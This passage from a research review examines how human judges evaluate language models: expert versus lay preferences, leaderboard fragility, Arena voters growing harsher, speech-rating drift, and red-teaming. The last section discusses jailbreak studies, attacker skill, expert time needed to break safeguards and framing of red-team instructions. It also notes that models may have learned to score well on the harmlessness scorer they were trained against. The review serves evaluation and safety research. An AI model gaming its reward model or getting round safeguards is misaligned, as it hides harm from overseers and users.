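All these comparisons vary domain expertise much more than familiarity with LLMs. MFA readers know fiction and professional translators know translation, but people in either group may or may not use chatbots every day. Marco and colleagues list earlier exposure to AI writing among the influences they could not measure. Ferstler and colleagues asked their readers about AI use, but 15 people are too few to separate its effect from differences in taste.

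Familiarity with LLMs could affect a reader's preference in at least two ways that look identical in a preference score. The reader might recognise a chatbot's style and mark the text down because of its origin. Or the reader might have seen the same phrases so often that they now seem stale, and dislike the text without thinking about who wrote it.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon have indirect evidence on this question. Pangram, the automatic detector, flagged 97% of the prompted AI texts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among prompted texts, MFA readers were much less likely to choose an excerpt with a high detector score, but general readers were not any less likely to. So the MFA readers disliked something associated with high detector scores. Measured features of style, mainly the density of clichés, accounted for about 16% of that effect. The rest could come from unmeasured qualities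 of the prose or from readers recognising AI.

In interviews, many of the writers were shocked to learn that they had chosen AI texts, and one had expected to be better at telling the difference. They had evidently not recognised the texts they liked as AI, but they may have recognised some of the texts they rejected and marked them down for that reason.

Ferstler and colleagues provide a better test, because they asked readers which translation they thought was the machine's. Readers were right in 17 of 30 comparisons, close to chance. In 28 of the 30, they thought the version they preferred was the human one. This included all 11 comparisons in which they preferred the machine's version and 17 of the 19 in which they preferred the human version. Those 17 were their only correct guesses. Readers' guesses about the source therefore added almost no information beyond their preferences.

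This suggests that readers can prefer human work without being able to recognise it. It doesn't show whether readers enjoy a text less because they wrongly suspect a machine wrote it, or suspect a machine because they dislike the text. To find out, researchers could randomly label the same texts "human" or "AI" and measure how much the ratings change. Including frequent and infrequent chatbot users, with and without writing training in each group, would show whether familiarity with LLMs changes how much the labels matter.

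### Expert and crowd leaderboards

Differences of this size would change the order of a leaderboard. In an Elo ranking based on the prose study's quality verdicts, general readers would place the prompted AI texts about 52 points above the human writers' texts, while MFA readers would place them about 177 points below.

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) measures how few votes one would have to remove from a leaderboard to change its top-ranked model. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, removing two of the 57,477 votes was enough. On MT-bench, a set of 80 designed questions with expert annotators, it took removing 92 of 3,355.

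Two votes can matter that much because, in the Bradley–Terry model, each vote pulls on a model's score in proportion to the difference between the result and the predicted chance of winning. If a model has a 95% chance of beating a weak opponent, a win pulls its score up by 0.05 and a loss pulls it down by 0.95, so one loss offsets 19 wins. Both of the decisive Arena votes were upsets, in which a version of GPT-4 lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

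Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more stable because of its expert annotators and carefully written questions, but in their own results the annotators appear to be the smaller factor. Both collections also include votes from an AI judge. The table shows the share of votes whose removal changes the leader.

| | Human votes | AI judge's votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.003% | 0.018% |
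| MT-bench | 2.74% | 1.67% |

Replacing people with an AI judge changes the figure by a factor of about five on Chatbot Arena and less than two on MT-bench. Moving from Chatbot Arena to MT-bench changes it by a factor of about 90 with the AI judge and nearly 800 with people, so most of the difference seems to come from the questions and the models. MT-bench covers only six models, and its top two were GPT-4 and an early Claude. The top two on Chatbot Arena were versions of GPT-4 released within months of each other. When two models are almost equally good, a few votes will decide their order, no matter who casts them.

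Expertise may still have made the human votes more stable. Human votes were more stable than the AI judge's on MT-bench, where experts voted, and less stable on Chatbot Arena, where the public voted. A proper comparison would give both groups the same questions and answers, as Freitag and colleagues did with translations. A stable ranking can also be inaccurate, since a panel that always rewards the longer answer would produce a very stable one. The Arena votes come from a single period, and voting habits on the site have changed over time.

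### Is expert preference a better standard?

Experts and ordinary readers probably prefer the same translations, but professionals are better placed to notice when a translation misstates the original. In Freitag's study, two separate groups of professionals using different methods produced almost the same ranking, and most of the major errors they marked were mistranslations. Crowd workers who gave a machine the top score were most likely missing errors.

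In the style task of the prose studies, readers also had a passage by the real author to compare with. MFA readers chose the prompted AI text 29% of the time and agreed with one another fairly well (κ = 0.58). General readers were evenly divided and hardly agreed with one another (κ = 0.10). It seems fair to trust the MFA readers more on whether a text sounds like Han Kang.

Writing quality is harder to judge because there is no original to check against. Higher agreement among the experts shows that they share a standard, but people who trained in similar programmes might share a standard even if it isn't a good one. General readers who find a plain excerpt more enjoyable are right about their own enjoyment, and their verdicts are better evidence of what the public will like.

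Experts don't always prefer human writing, either. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) analysed scores that three students of Korean language and literature gave to school essays. Essays by four language models averaged 71.8 points out of 100, against 53.4 for essays by pupils. Spelling and a suitably formal register accounted for 45% of the gap. The pupils had the highest average for creative content, but the three judges agreed poorly on that criterion. The judges had also helped write the scoring guide after learning which earlier essays were AI-generated, so their scores may partly reflect what they believed about the source. The same judges would have produced a smaller gap with a guide that gave more points for creativity and fewer for spelling.

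In some fields, experts may not share a standard. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a small language model predict nine technology specialists' scores for business proposals. Before any adjustment, the model matched 34% of one specialist's scores exactly and 2% of another's, which suggests that the two scored very differently. Giving the model each specialist's own description of their criteria made its predictions worse for seven of the nine. The model may have been too weak to use the descriptions, and the specialists wrote them after scoring. But people who judge well often can't explain how they do it, as the detection studies also found.

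After learning that some of the excerpts they preferred were AI-generated, one trained writer told Chakrabarty and Dhillon that they had looked mainly for readability and worried that they had chosen the easier text over the more unusual one. Marco and colleagues associate this preference for easier text with lay readers, and the writer would apparently have rejected it on reflection.

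## Do judges become harsher towards the same system over time?

The cues people use to detect machine-written text go out of date when the models change. People's standards can also change while a model stays the same, so an evaluator who recruits judges the same way each year may still get a different judge pool. Clark and colleagues recruited their crowd workers before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Anyone who uses the same website and entry rules at the end of 2026 will recruit people who have had four years to get used to chatbots.

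The chatbots have also improved. Chen and colleagues calculated that the average rating of models on Arena rose by 245 Elo points between May 2023 and August 2024. A model drawn at random from the August 2024 votes should score about 78% against one drawn from the May 2023 votes, counting a tie as half a win.

Users often complain that a chatbot has got worse. Sometimes they are right, because companies change the model behind a product name. But users also judge a chatbot against what they expect, and better chatbots may have raised their expectations. To tell whether the system or the expectations changed, researchers need people to judge an unchanged system repeatedly over a long period without knowing which system it is.

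### A million votes on unchanged models

Arena's voting records allow such a test because the site kept some older models in its comparisons for many months and showed voters the models' names only after they had voted. Chen and colleagues took the votes from 1 May 2023 to 14 August 2024 and kept those in which both models were fixed versions. These were either dated releases that the vendor describes as unchanging, such as gpt-4-0314, or models that anyone can download, such as llama-2-70b-chat. The researchers excluded 23 names that could refer to a changing model, such as gemini-pro, which left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models.

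They then estimated the trend within pairs. For a vote on pair p, cast t months after the start, the chance that the voter marks both answers as bad is

P(both bad) = α_p + β t.

All pairs share the slope β, which measures how verdicts on the same two models change from month to month. Each pair has its own baseline α_p, which accounts for how good its two models are, so new models joining the site can't create a slope just by being better or worse than the old ones.

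The estimate of β was 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18), a steep rise given that voters rejected both answers in only 17.1% of these votes overall. The table shows the monthly changes in percentage points. Its last row covers only pairs whose ratings differ by at least 20 Elo points.

| Outcome | May 2023 to August 2024 | January to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are bad | +1.71 | +1.91 |
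| One answer wins | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Tie | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | +0.13 | 0.00 |

A simple count shows the same trend. Fourteen pairs of systems received at least 50 votes between May and October 2023, and at least 50 more between February and August 2024. Voters rejected both answers more often in the later period for every pair, and the average share of votes rejecting both rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

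The site's overall figures don't show this. Across all votes, the share was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Better models should have lowered it, but voters had become harder to satisfy, and the two changes roughly cancelled out.

The evidence that the ranking stayed stable is good only for 2024. In the first months, the stronger model's share of decisive votes fell to 9.4 percentage points below its May 2023 level, and from December 2023 it stayed 4 to 6 points below that level. Those early figures rest on few votes, because 92% of the votes on these pairs came in 2024. Given the margin of error, the share could have changed by at most about 1.9 points in either direction from January to August 2024, while rejections rose by about 14 points.

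### Why can absolute verdicts drift on their own?

In the threshold model from the first section, a voter rejects both answers if neither reaches the threshold r. A voter who perceives two answers as a 6 and a 5 picks the 6 when r is 4. If a year of using better chatbots raises r to 7, the same voter rejects both, but the voter wouldn't pick the 5 at any threshold.

Rejections would also rise if voters looked more closely and noticed flaws they used to miss, which would lower the perceived qualities and leave r unchanged. Chen and colleagues call voters "pickier" in either case, because the votes can't be used to tell the two cases apart. The distinction matters for expertise because judges become more skilled when they learn to spot flaws such as invented citations, but only stricter when they get used to better answers.

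The threshold model alone doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. When r rises, some comparisons stop producing a winner, and the stronger model may have done unusually well in those. Suppose the stronger of two models wins on 24 of 40 easy questions and 45 of 60 hard ones, giving it 69% of the decisive votes. If voters later reject both answers to a random half of the hard questions, its share falls to about 66%, although no voter has changed their mind about which answer is better. Chen and colleagues therefore base their prediction of a stable ranking on research on comparative judgment, according to which people can choose between two things in front of them without a remembered standard.

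Even if the models' ranking stays the same, the drift can make them look closer together. Chen and colleagues' ratings count a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model. If the stronger model wins two-thirds of the votes that pick a winner, and those votes fall from 64% to 50% of the total, its lead shrinks from about 75 Elo points to 58. A leaderboard that drops "both are bad" votes avoids this.

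### Did the questions, the models or the website change?

Voters might also have rejected more answers because the answers really were worse, or because something about the site was different. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis under many conditions to check. Some of the results, in percentage points a month, are:

| Votes or controls | Rise in "both are bad" |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | +1.71 |
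| With controls for the prompt's language, type and difficulty | +1.63 |
| Easy English prompts without follow-up questions | +1.30 |
| Both models are dated OpenAI or Anthropic versions | +1.41 |
| Both models have downloadable weights | +2.12 |
| Both models have stable answer lengths | +1.16 |
| Trend between major changes to the voting page | +2.61 |
| Trend between any two changes to the voting page | +1.03 |
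| Last week of the data left out | +1.56 |

People may have started asking harder questions. The log doesn't include the prompts, but it does include labels that a language model gave each prompt, such as whether it requires domain knowledge or creativity. Controlling for these labels barely changed the trend.

The labels are crude, however. Together with the length of the prompt and the conversation, they explain only 2% of the variation in votes within pairs, so prompts may have changed in ways that nobody recorded. Chen and colleagues estimated that unrecorded features would have to be linked to the date 36 times as strongly as the recorded ones to account for the whole trend, if a complete description of the prompts would explain 2.6% of the variation. If it would explain 10%, they would have to be linked only 2.7 times as strongly. Nobody knows which percentage is closer to the truth.

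Identical prompts would make a better test. Among prompts marked in the log as recurring often, the rise was 1.61 points a month, but the standard error was 0.96, so the true rise could be zero.

A company can also change how it runs a fixed version of a model, for example by giving it new hidden instructions or a lower length limit. This would often change how much the model writes, so the researchers measured the length of each model's answers over time. Only 8 of the 40 models they checked had stable answer lengths. The rise in the rejection rate was smaller for pairs of these 8 models, at 1.16 points, but voters also rejected these pairs less often overall. Relative to the average rejection rate, the rise was about 10% a month both for these pairs and for the full set.

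The site's programmers changed the voting page 56 times in this period, 11 of them substantially. Rejections rose or fell by an average of 1.6 points at the large changes and by the same amount on arbitrary dates, so the changes don't seem to have affected rejections much.

On 7 August 2024, in the last week of the data, the site's daily votes rose from about 5,800 to 7,500, and rejections of the same pairs jumped by 8.7 points. People's standards are unlikely to rise that much overnight, so the jump probably came from different visitors or different questions. Most of the trend remains without that week, but the jump shows that something other than gradually rising standards can change the rejection rate a lot.

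### Long-time voters and newcomers

Products often get lower ratings over time because enthusiasts buy them first and later buyers like them less. Arena's voters could have changed in a similar way, so Chen and colleagues used the scrambled identifiers in the log to compare each voter's earlier and later votes. Among the 24,508 identifiers that appear over at least a month, "both are bad" votes on the same pairs rose by 1.90 points a month. When the same identifier judged the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points, based on only 11,642 votes.

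Newcomers became harsher too. Among the first votes recorded for each identifier, the chance of a "both are bad" vote rose by 1.25 points with each later month of arrival. Someone who first voted in mid-2024 was therefore more likely to reject a given pair than someone who first voted in mid-2023, even though neither had any recorded practice on the site. Practice may also make judges harsher, since in any given month people with at least ten earlier votes were 2.6 points more likely to vote "both are bad".

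The strength of the models in a voter's previous comparison had no measurable effect on how harshly they judged the next one. The same voter's verdicts were even very slightly milder after seeing a strong model. This fits the idea that people's standards shift slowly with everything they have seen.

All these comparisons are less certain because voters are identified by network address. A home connection's address can change, so some apparent newcomers may have voted before. A university may put many people behind one address, so what looks like one voter may be a succession of students. Later newcomers may also differ from earlier ones in ways other than having more experience of AI.

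Voters' familiarity with LLMs is a plausible cause of the rise, but Chen and colleagues could not measure it because the log doesn't record which other chatbots voters use or how much they know about them. The average quality of the models on Arena can't stand in for familiarity, because it rose almost linearly over time (r = .99), and anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit the votes equally well.

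To get closer to the cause, the researchers suggest giving people stronger or weaker AI to use for similar tasks, then asking them all to rate the same saved answers. Some of those answers could contain known flaws, to distinguish checking answers more closely from requiring better answers for the same rating.

We also don't know what happened after August 2024. The rise can't have continued at the same pace for long, since another 28 months would add 48 percentage points.

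### Removing the drift

If voters become harsher towards every model, the change in pairs with some models should predict the change in pairs with others. Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 fixed models with plenty of votes. For each model, they estimated how much more often voters rejected both answers in each month, using only pairs that did not include that model. They then subtracted these estimates from the model's own monthly rejection rates and measured the remaining trend. For example, if rejections on all the other pairs were 5 points higher in June than in January, they subtracted 5 points from the model's June rate.

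Using the unchanged models as anchors for one another removed about 86% of the drift. The average trend fell from +1.40 to +0.19 points a month, and the number of models that appeared to have got significantly worse fell from 17 of 18 to three.

This makes it very unlikely that 17 models each got worse for separate reasons. But harder questions would also affect all the models at once, so it doesn't show that the voters caused the change. The evidence about voters comes mainly from the comparisons within identifiers, and from the fact that the trend changed little when the researchers controlled for the prompts.

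### Researchers who may have become more lenient

Not all judges become harsher. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 Duke University researchers to rate research ideas in their own fields on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. Each time, the researchers rated six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea from a recent paper. The human-written idea was the same both times, but nobody had told the researchers it would return. They gave every idea an overall score from 0 to 10 and rated eight qualities, such as originality and clarity.

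Between the two rounds, the team adjusted an AI evaluator to match the first round's scores. It then chose six ideas for each researcher from the same pool of 100 as the first six. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher than the first, but the score of the unchanged human-written idea also rose, by 0.44 points. After the team subtracted each researcher's change on that idea, the change for the new selection was −0.16 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.45.

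The correction may be wrong, because the rise of 0.44 was not statistically significant (p = .12). Individual scores varied a lot between rounds. The paper calculates that one researcher's score for an idea would have to change by about 4.4 points to show with confidence that their opinion had changed. With only one repeated idea per person, random variation could easily hide a real improvement of a few tenths of a point.

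The AI-generated ideas give another reason to doubt that the researchers became more lenient in general. On average, 2.8 of the six appeared in both rounds, so the researchers unknowingly rated those twice as well. Among the AI ideas that appeared in only one round, those in the second round scored 0.57 points higher than those in the first. The average gain across all the AI ideas was 0.29, so scores for the repeated ideas must have hardly changed. This calculation is rough because the overlap differed from person to person, but researchers who had become more lenient in general should have scored the repeated ideas higher too.

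The researchers' priorities seem to have changed less than their scores. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much each of the eight qualities contributed to the overall score and found no significant change between rounds. Similarly, Arena voters changed how often they accepted an answer but not, in 2024, which model they preferred. Zhang's study covered a much shorter period, though, and its judges, if they changed at all, moved in the opposite direction from Arena's voters. An evaluator therefore can't correct old scores by assuming that people have become harsher.

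### Old voices in new company

Researchers who study synthetic speech have compared old and new ratings over longer periods. They often use the mean opinion score (MOS), the average of listeners' ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings are absolute verdicts, since listeners rate one recording at a time.

Cooper and Yamagishi (2021), in *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?*, collected recordings from competitions held between 2008 and 2020 and added some newer systems. They had 304 listeners rate 187 systems, including natural human voices, in a single test. Within each competition or group of systems, the new scores correlated closely with the old ones (0.91 to 0.99). The scores typically differed by 0.1 to 0.8 points, depending on the competition. The listeners were native Japanese speakers rating English recordings, so time was not the only difference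 between the new and old ratings.

*Back to the Future* (Le Maguer, King and Harte, 2022) found a larger change. People rated leading systems from a 2013 competition alongside four modern ones, and the old systems scored a point lower than they had in 2013.

Listeners might have raised their standards over those nine years, but the modern voices in the same test could also have made the old ones sound worse. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, tested how the other systems in a test affect a system's ratings. They had a separate group of listeners rate each of four sets, made up of the best 93, 46, 23 and 11 of their 187 systems.

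The worst system in the set of 11 scored 1.28 points lower there than it had among all 187. No listener in the large test had given any of these 11 systems the lowest rating, but many in the small test did. People tend to use the whole rating scale whatever the quality of the recordings, which is called range-equalising bias. The listeners in the new tests were native English speakers, which may account for some of the change. But the systems that ranked low in each set had the largest drops, as one would expect if ratings depended on the other systems in the test.

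The order of the systems was stable only where the differences were clear. Cooper and Yamagishi note that the old systems kept their order in the 2022 comparison with modern voices. But among the top 11 systems in their own study, scores from the smallest test correlated at only 0.42 with the original scores. The original test showed only two significant differences among those 11 systems, and both remained.

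*Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, an announcement by the Irish research centre ADAPT, describes four later experiments that Le Maguer, Harte and King based on the 2013 competition. They too found that a system's MOS depended on the presence of both better and worse systems in the test.

Scores can be very steady when the test stays the same. In *MOS vs. AB*, Camp, Kenter and colleagues (2023) repeated listening tests that Google had run during the previous year or so. Each MOS test contained recordings from only one system, so no other system could influence the ratings. The average score changed by 0.015 points, with a margin of error of 0.021. A year may be too short for speech ratings to drift, and Camp and colleagues chose that period partly because they expected no drift.

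Together, these results suggest that much of the full-point drop comes from the other voices in the test. That explanation fits Arena less well. Models there were also compared with better ones over time, but newcomers were harsher from their first recorded vote, before they had seen any of those better models on the site. Their standard probably came from elsewhere, such as the chatbots they already used, unless they differed from earlier newcomers in some other way.

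Readers can't see either effect by comparing published scores. Cooper and Yamagishi give the example of Tacotron 2, a speech system that scored 4.53 in its original 2018 paper, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. The three tests differed in their listeners, sentences and the way researchers had trained the system, so the scores do not show a decline. But a new system that scored 4.0 in the 2022 test would have beaten Tacotron 2 by a point there, yet looked half a point worse when compared with Tacotron 2's 2018 score.

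### Training on labels from different years

Developers also use people's verdicts to train models, and an old verdict may reflect a standard that people no longer apply. Suppose a company asks judges whether answers are acceptable. In 2023, they accept 80% of an old model's answers. In 2024, they judge a better model's answers. They would have accepted 88% of these in 2023, but they have become harsher and accept only 76%. If the company merges the two sets of verdicts, it will train its next model to prefer the old model's style, because the better model's answers were judged more strictly.

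Recording the date of each label would reveal the drift but not its size. To measure that, the company would need judges in both years to rate some of the same answers. Even then, removing the drift may not be the right choice. Chen and colleagues point out that if people's needs have grown, a measure of current satisfaction should reflect that. A developer who wants to please users in 2026 has reason to trust recent labels more, but one who wants to know whether models have improved needs a fixed standard.

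Speech researchers have met the same problem when training programs to predict listeners' ratings. Cooper (2025), in *Progress and Challenges in DNN-based Objective Quality Assessment of Synthesized Speech*, warns against simply merging scores from separate listening tests. One solution is to convert the scores into preferences. If a listener gave one recording a 4 and another a 3, the program learns only that the listener preferred the first. Cooper reports that this approach made predictions less sensitive to range-equalising bias and allowed researchers to combine several collections of ratings.

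But the conversion loses information. A program that learns only from preferences can't distinguish a choice between two excellent answers from a choice between two bad ones, so it can't learn what people find acceptable. Chen and colleagues suggest asking judges for both verdicts on every comparison.

Relative labels could also go out of date. In the study by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, trained writers and general readers had opposite preferences between the same human and AI excerpts, so a change in who judges, or in what judges have learned to notice, can reverse a choice. If people grow tired of a chatbot's stock phrases, they may start to prefer a plainer answer they would once have rejected. The Arena votes from 2024 show no such shift on average, but opposite changes in different pairs of models could cancel out.

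## Does red-team success measure the system or the people attacking it?

An attack success rate depends on the attacker's skill as well as on the judgment of whoever decides whether an attack succeeded. A skilled red-teamer gets worse behaviour out of the same chatbot than an unskilled one does, whereas a reader in a detection study can't change the articles they judge.

### 324 crowd workers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large exercise at the AI company Anthropic that ended a few months before ChatGPT came out. The researchers hired 324 American crowd workers, nearly all through Amazon Mechanical Turk, to talk to an AI assistant and try to make it behave badly. About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the 38,961 attempts.

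The researchers also estimated how effective each worker was, based on how harmful the assistant's replies became. Some workers were much more effective than others. Skill may not explain all of the difference, because Mechanical Turk workers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, which gave them a reason to hurry. Some of them repeated nearly identical attempts with little thought about whether the attempts would work.

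The exercise compared models of three sizes with different safety measures. One measure, which generated 16 replies and offered only the least harmful, made models the hardest to attack at every size. Ganguli and colleagues checked whether a few very active or very effective workers had produced the results. After they adjusted for both, the main comparison of models did not change significantly.

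The researchers assigned workers to models at random and didn't tell them which model they had, so each model probably faced a similar mix of attackers. A more skilled crowd might have raised the success rate on every model without changing how the models ranked. But random assignment doesn't make these success rates comparable with those from another exercise that used different people.

### A better crowd and the same chatbot

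Some invented numbers show how far the rate can move. Suppose 95% of the people attacking a chatbot succeed on 1% of their attempts, and the other 5%, who are skilled, succeed on 20%. If everyone makes the same number of attempts, the pooled success rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%.

If the skilled share rises to 20%, the rate becomes

0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 20% = 4.8%.

The chatbot now looks more than twice as vulnerable, although nobody has changed it.

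Over 20 attempts, an ordinary attacker has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once, and a skilled one has a 99% chance. The share of people who succeed therefore changes with the pool too, but by a different factor:

| | 5% skilled | 20% skilled |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | 1.95% | 4.8% |
| People with at least one success in 20 attempts | 22% | 34% |

The success rate per attempt helps estimate how often a chatbot will misbehave, provided its real attackers resemble the test pool. The success rate per person estimates how many such people would eventually get what they wanted. Neither measures how much work a capable attacker would need, which matters most when a single success could do serious damage. Evaluators can measure that by timing how long experts take to succeed for the first time. If each attempt takes ten minutes, a skilled attacker in this example needs 50 minutes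 on average and an ordinary one nearly 17 hours. Adding more ordinary attackers to the pool lowers the success rate per attempt, but the skilled attacker still needs 50 minutes.

The rate per attempt also depends on how many attempts each person makes, even if the people and the chatbot stay the same. If the skilled 5% made half of all the attempts, the pooled rate would be 10.5% instead of 1.95%. If everyone stopped at their first success or after 20 attempts, it would be about 1.3%, because the skilled attackers would succeed early and so make a smaller share of the attempts.

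Readers can't use the pooled success rate per attempt to calculate what share of people succeed. With p = 1.95% and k = 20, the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k predicts that 33% of people would succeed within 20 attempts, but the true figure is 22%. The formula assumes that everyone has the same chance of success, but here a few people had most of the successes.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect with harmful requests rather than people. In their experiment, the average success rate stayed around 20% per attempt under most test conditions. The share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts varied much more, because successes were spread over more requests in some conditions than in others. They also criticise a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% with 392 attempts per request and another scored 31% with only one.

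### How much better are experienced attackers?

*Don't Listen To Me* (2024) is one of the few studies that compare novices and experts directly. In it, 92 people tried to make GPT-3.5 write a fake news story. Before the experiment, they rated their knowledge of jailbreaking, or getting round a model's restrictions, from 1 to 10. The researchers called people with ratings of 1–5 novices and those with ratings of 6–10 experts, and recruited equal numbers of each. Everyone could make as many attempts as they liked. Annotators scored each reply from 0 for a refusal to 3 for a detailed answer.

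Experts were more likely to get a best score of 2 or 3, while some novices got only refusals. Experts also had higher total scores over all their attempts, although making more attempts can also raise a total. The paper shows these differences in charts but gives a significance test only for whether help from ChatGPT made people more successful. Few participants rated themselves 8 or above, so the "experts" were mostly people with moderate confidence in their knowledge.

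The rating covered jailbreaking specifically, and even the novices had used ChatGPT before, so the study is better evidence about knowledge of the red-teaming task than about general familiarity with LLMs. General chatbot use made little or no difference in most of the larger detection and Turing test samples, and none of the studies discussed here tested whether it helps an attacker.

The novices tried more varied approaches than the experts, possibly because they had seen fewer examples. Most of the experts imitated approaches they already knew. A red team of only experts could therefore have a high success rate and still miss something that a newcomer would try.

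Some recent work reports how experienced red-teamers are without comparing groups. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested a defence over thousands of hours of red-teaming, to which the researchers invited 405 people. Applicants described themselves as new, part-time or hobbyist attackers, or full-time hunters of "bug bounties", the rewards companies pay for reports of security flaws. Most had some experience. But these labels describe everyone invited, and not all of them took part, so those who attacked the system may have had a different mix of experience.

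A job title may also be a poor guide to experience. *Organization Matters* (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who worked in red-teaming or closely with it. More than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience, and the most experienced had four years.

Replacing human attackers with AI gives better evidence that the attacker matters. *GPT-Red* (2026) used test environments where human red-teamers had already written attacks. The researchers removed those attacks and had GPT-Red, a model trained for red-teaming, write new ones. Its success rate was substantially higher than the humans'. Because the environments were the same, the humans' lower rate partly reflected the limits of their attacks. People had already supplied the scenarios in these tests, however, and the paper notes that GPT-Red isn't better than people at everything, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of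 attack that the model doesn't consider.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares how long experts needed to break the safeguards of two leading AI systems released six months apart. The institute, a government body that tests AI systems, looked for "universal jailbreaks", which work on many different forbidden requests, that would get the systems to help with biological misuse. Breaking the first system took 10 minutes of expert time, and breaking the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

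Experts have found a universal jailbreak for every system the institute has tested. Recording only whether they succeeded would therefore give both systems the same result, but the hours it took them differ greatly. The hours also avoid one problem with the pooled rate, because they don't depend on how many beginners took part.

The time experts need to break a system still depends on what they know. They broke the first system in 10 minutes using a weakness that was already public, so that figure excludes the time someone else spent discovering it. For the second system, they had to develop a new attack. Some of the 40-fold difference may therefore come from what was already public. If someone published the new attack, the next expert might need only minutes to use it on the same system.

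A single time for each system also doesn't show how much experts vary in speed. Another expert might have needed three hours, or 20. The institute expects a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack, which is plausible, but this is an expectation rather than a measurement.

### What did somebody ask them to find?

Equally skilled attackers can get different results if they have different instructions. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 automated. They found that the instructions and set-up varied in thirteen ways. For example, time limits ran from half an hour to two weeks, and participants ranged from crowd workers to licensed professionals. Some instructions defined harm in detail, while others didn't define it.

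The researchers then ran simulations that varied the instructions but not the attacker. They rewrote the instructions from five real exercises to make 45 versions and gave each version to one AI model, which attacked four other models and a copy of itself. After they removed failed responses, 20,812 attacks remained, and an AI judge decided which had succeeded.

| Instructions | Attack success rate |
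|---|---|
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm | 15.1% |
| Without a definition of harm | 18.7% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |

These differences don't prove that adding examples or removing a definition would change the rate, because whether a version had examples or a definition depended on which of the five original texts it came from, and those texts also differed in other ways.

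The researchers did deliberately vary the type of harm that attackers had to look for. A typical change in the type of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change in the model under attack. Those changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the focus of an exercise matters nearly as much as the choice of model. However, three of their five targets came from one company, Mistral. The choice of model would probably look much more important if the systems differed as much as the two that the UK institute compared.

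No people took part in the simulations, and the researchers kept participant expertise fixed, so we don't know whether experienced red-teamers would follow instructions as closely as the AI attacker did. Using a stronger model as the attacker produced the same main patterns but higher success rates on the same targets. Attacker skill and instructions therefore both mattered, at least for AI attackers.

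Results also depend on which harms people choose to target. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises and found that crowds with limited time concentrated on the harms that were easiest to produce, while subject specialists chose different risks and explored them in more detail. A low number of successful attacks in a difficult area may just mean that few people tried.

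A red team's success rate doesn't cover harms that nobody looked for, and Ganguli and colleagues found such gaps in their crowdworkers' attempts. Their models had learned some computer code, but none of the workers tested whether the models would write harmful programs. Staff who attacked the models informally also found kinds of attack that worked but were missing from the crowd's nearly 39,000 attempts.

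### Who decides that an attack worked?

Ganguli and colleagues had each worker rate the success of their own attacks from 0 to 4. Three other people also rated the attacks in 1,000 of the conversations. Agreement among the attacker and the three reviewers was low, with a Fleiss's κ (similar to Cohen's κ, but for more than two raters) of 0.32. κ rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker. If two people would agree half the time by chance, a κ of 0.55 means they agree on about 78% of attacks.

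Lack of domain expertise may explain some of the disagreement. A reply that gives dangerous technical instructions might be accurate or useless, and the researchers didn't know whether their workers could tell which. Someone without the relevant knowledge may count a confident but worthless answer as a successful attack.

Raters can also disagree because nobody has defined success clearly. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities from a published test, with reported success rates above 80% in this category. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's rules for only one of the requests, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A high success rate on such requests doesn't show that a system is dangerous.

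The choice of judge also affected one of Ganguli's main conclusions. The workers' own ratings showed no clear relationship between a model's size and how often attacks succeeded, but on an automatic harmlessness score, models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they got larger. That score also depended on human judgment, because the researchers had trained the scoring model on the workers' choices of the more harmful of two replies. They had then used the same scoring model to train the models with human feedback. Those models had learned to get good scores from it, so they may have looked safer than an independent judge would have found them.

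Personal experience can affect the verdict too, though it gave attackers no significant advantage in one study. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) had 225 people try to make a Google model break its safety rules, including those against hate speech and stereotypes about particular groups. The researchers planned for members of the targeted group to make half the attacks on that group and for outsiders to make the rest. Members were not significantly more successful than outsiders.

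Members of the targeted group were more likely than outsiders to judge that the model had broken the hate speech rule (50% of cases, compared with 41%). For stereotypes, the difference between 44% and 41% was not significant. For the two rules combined, the paper consistently gives 45% for members, but it gives 30% for outsiders in the text and 39% in the table. Neither figure fits the outsiders' rate of 41% on each rule separately.

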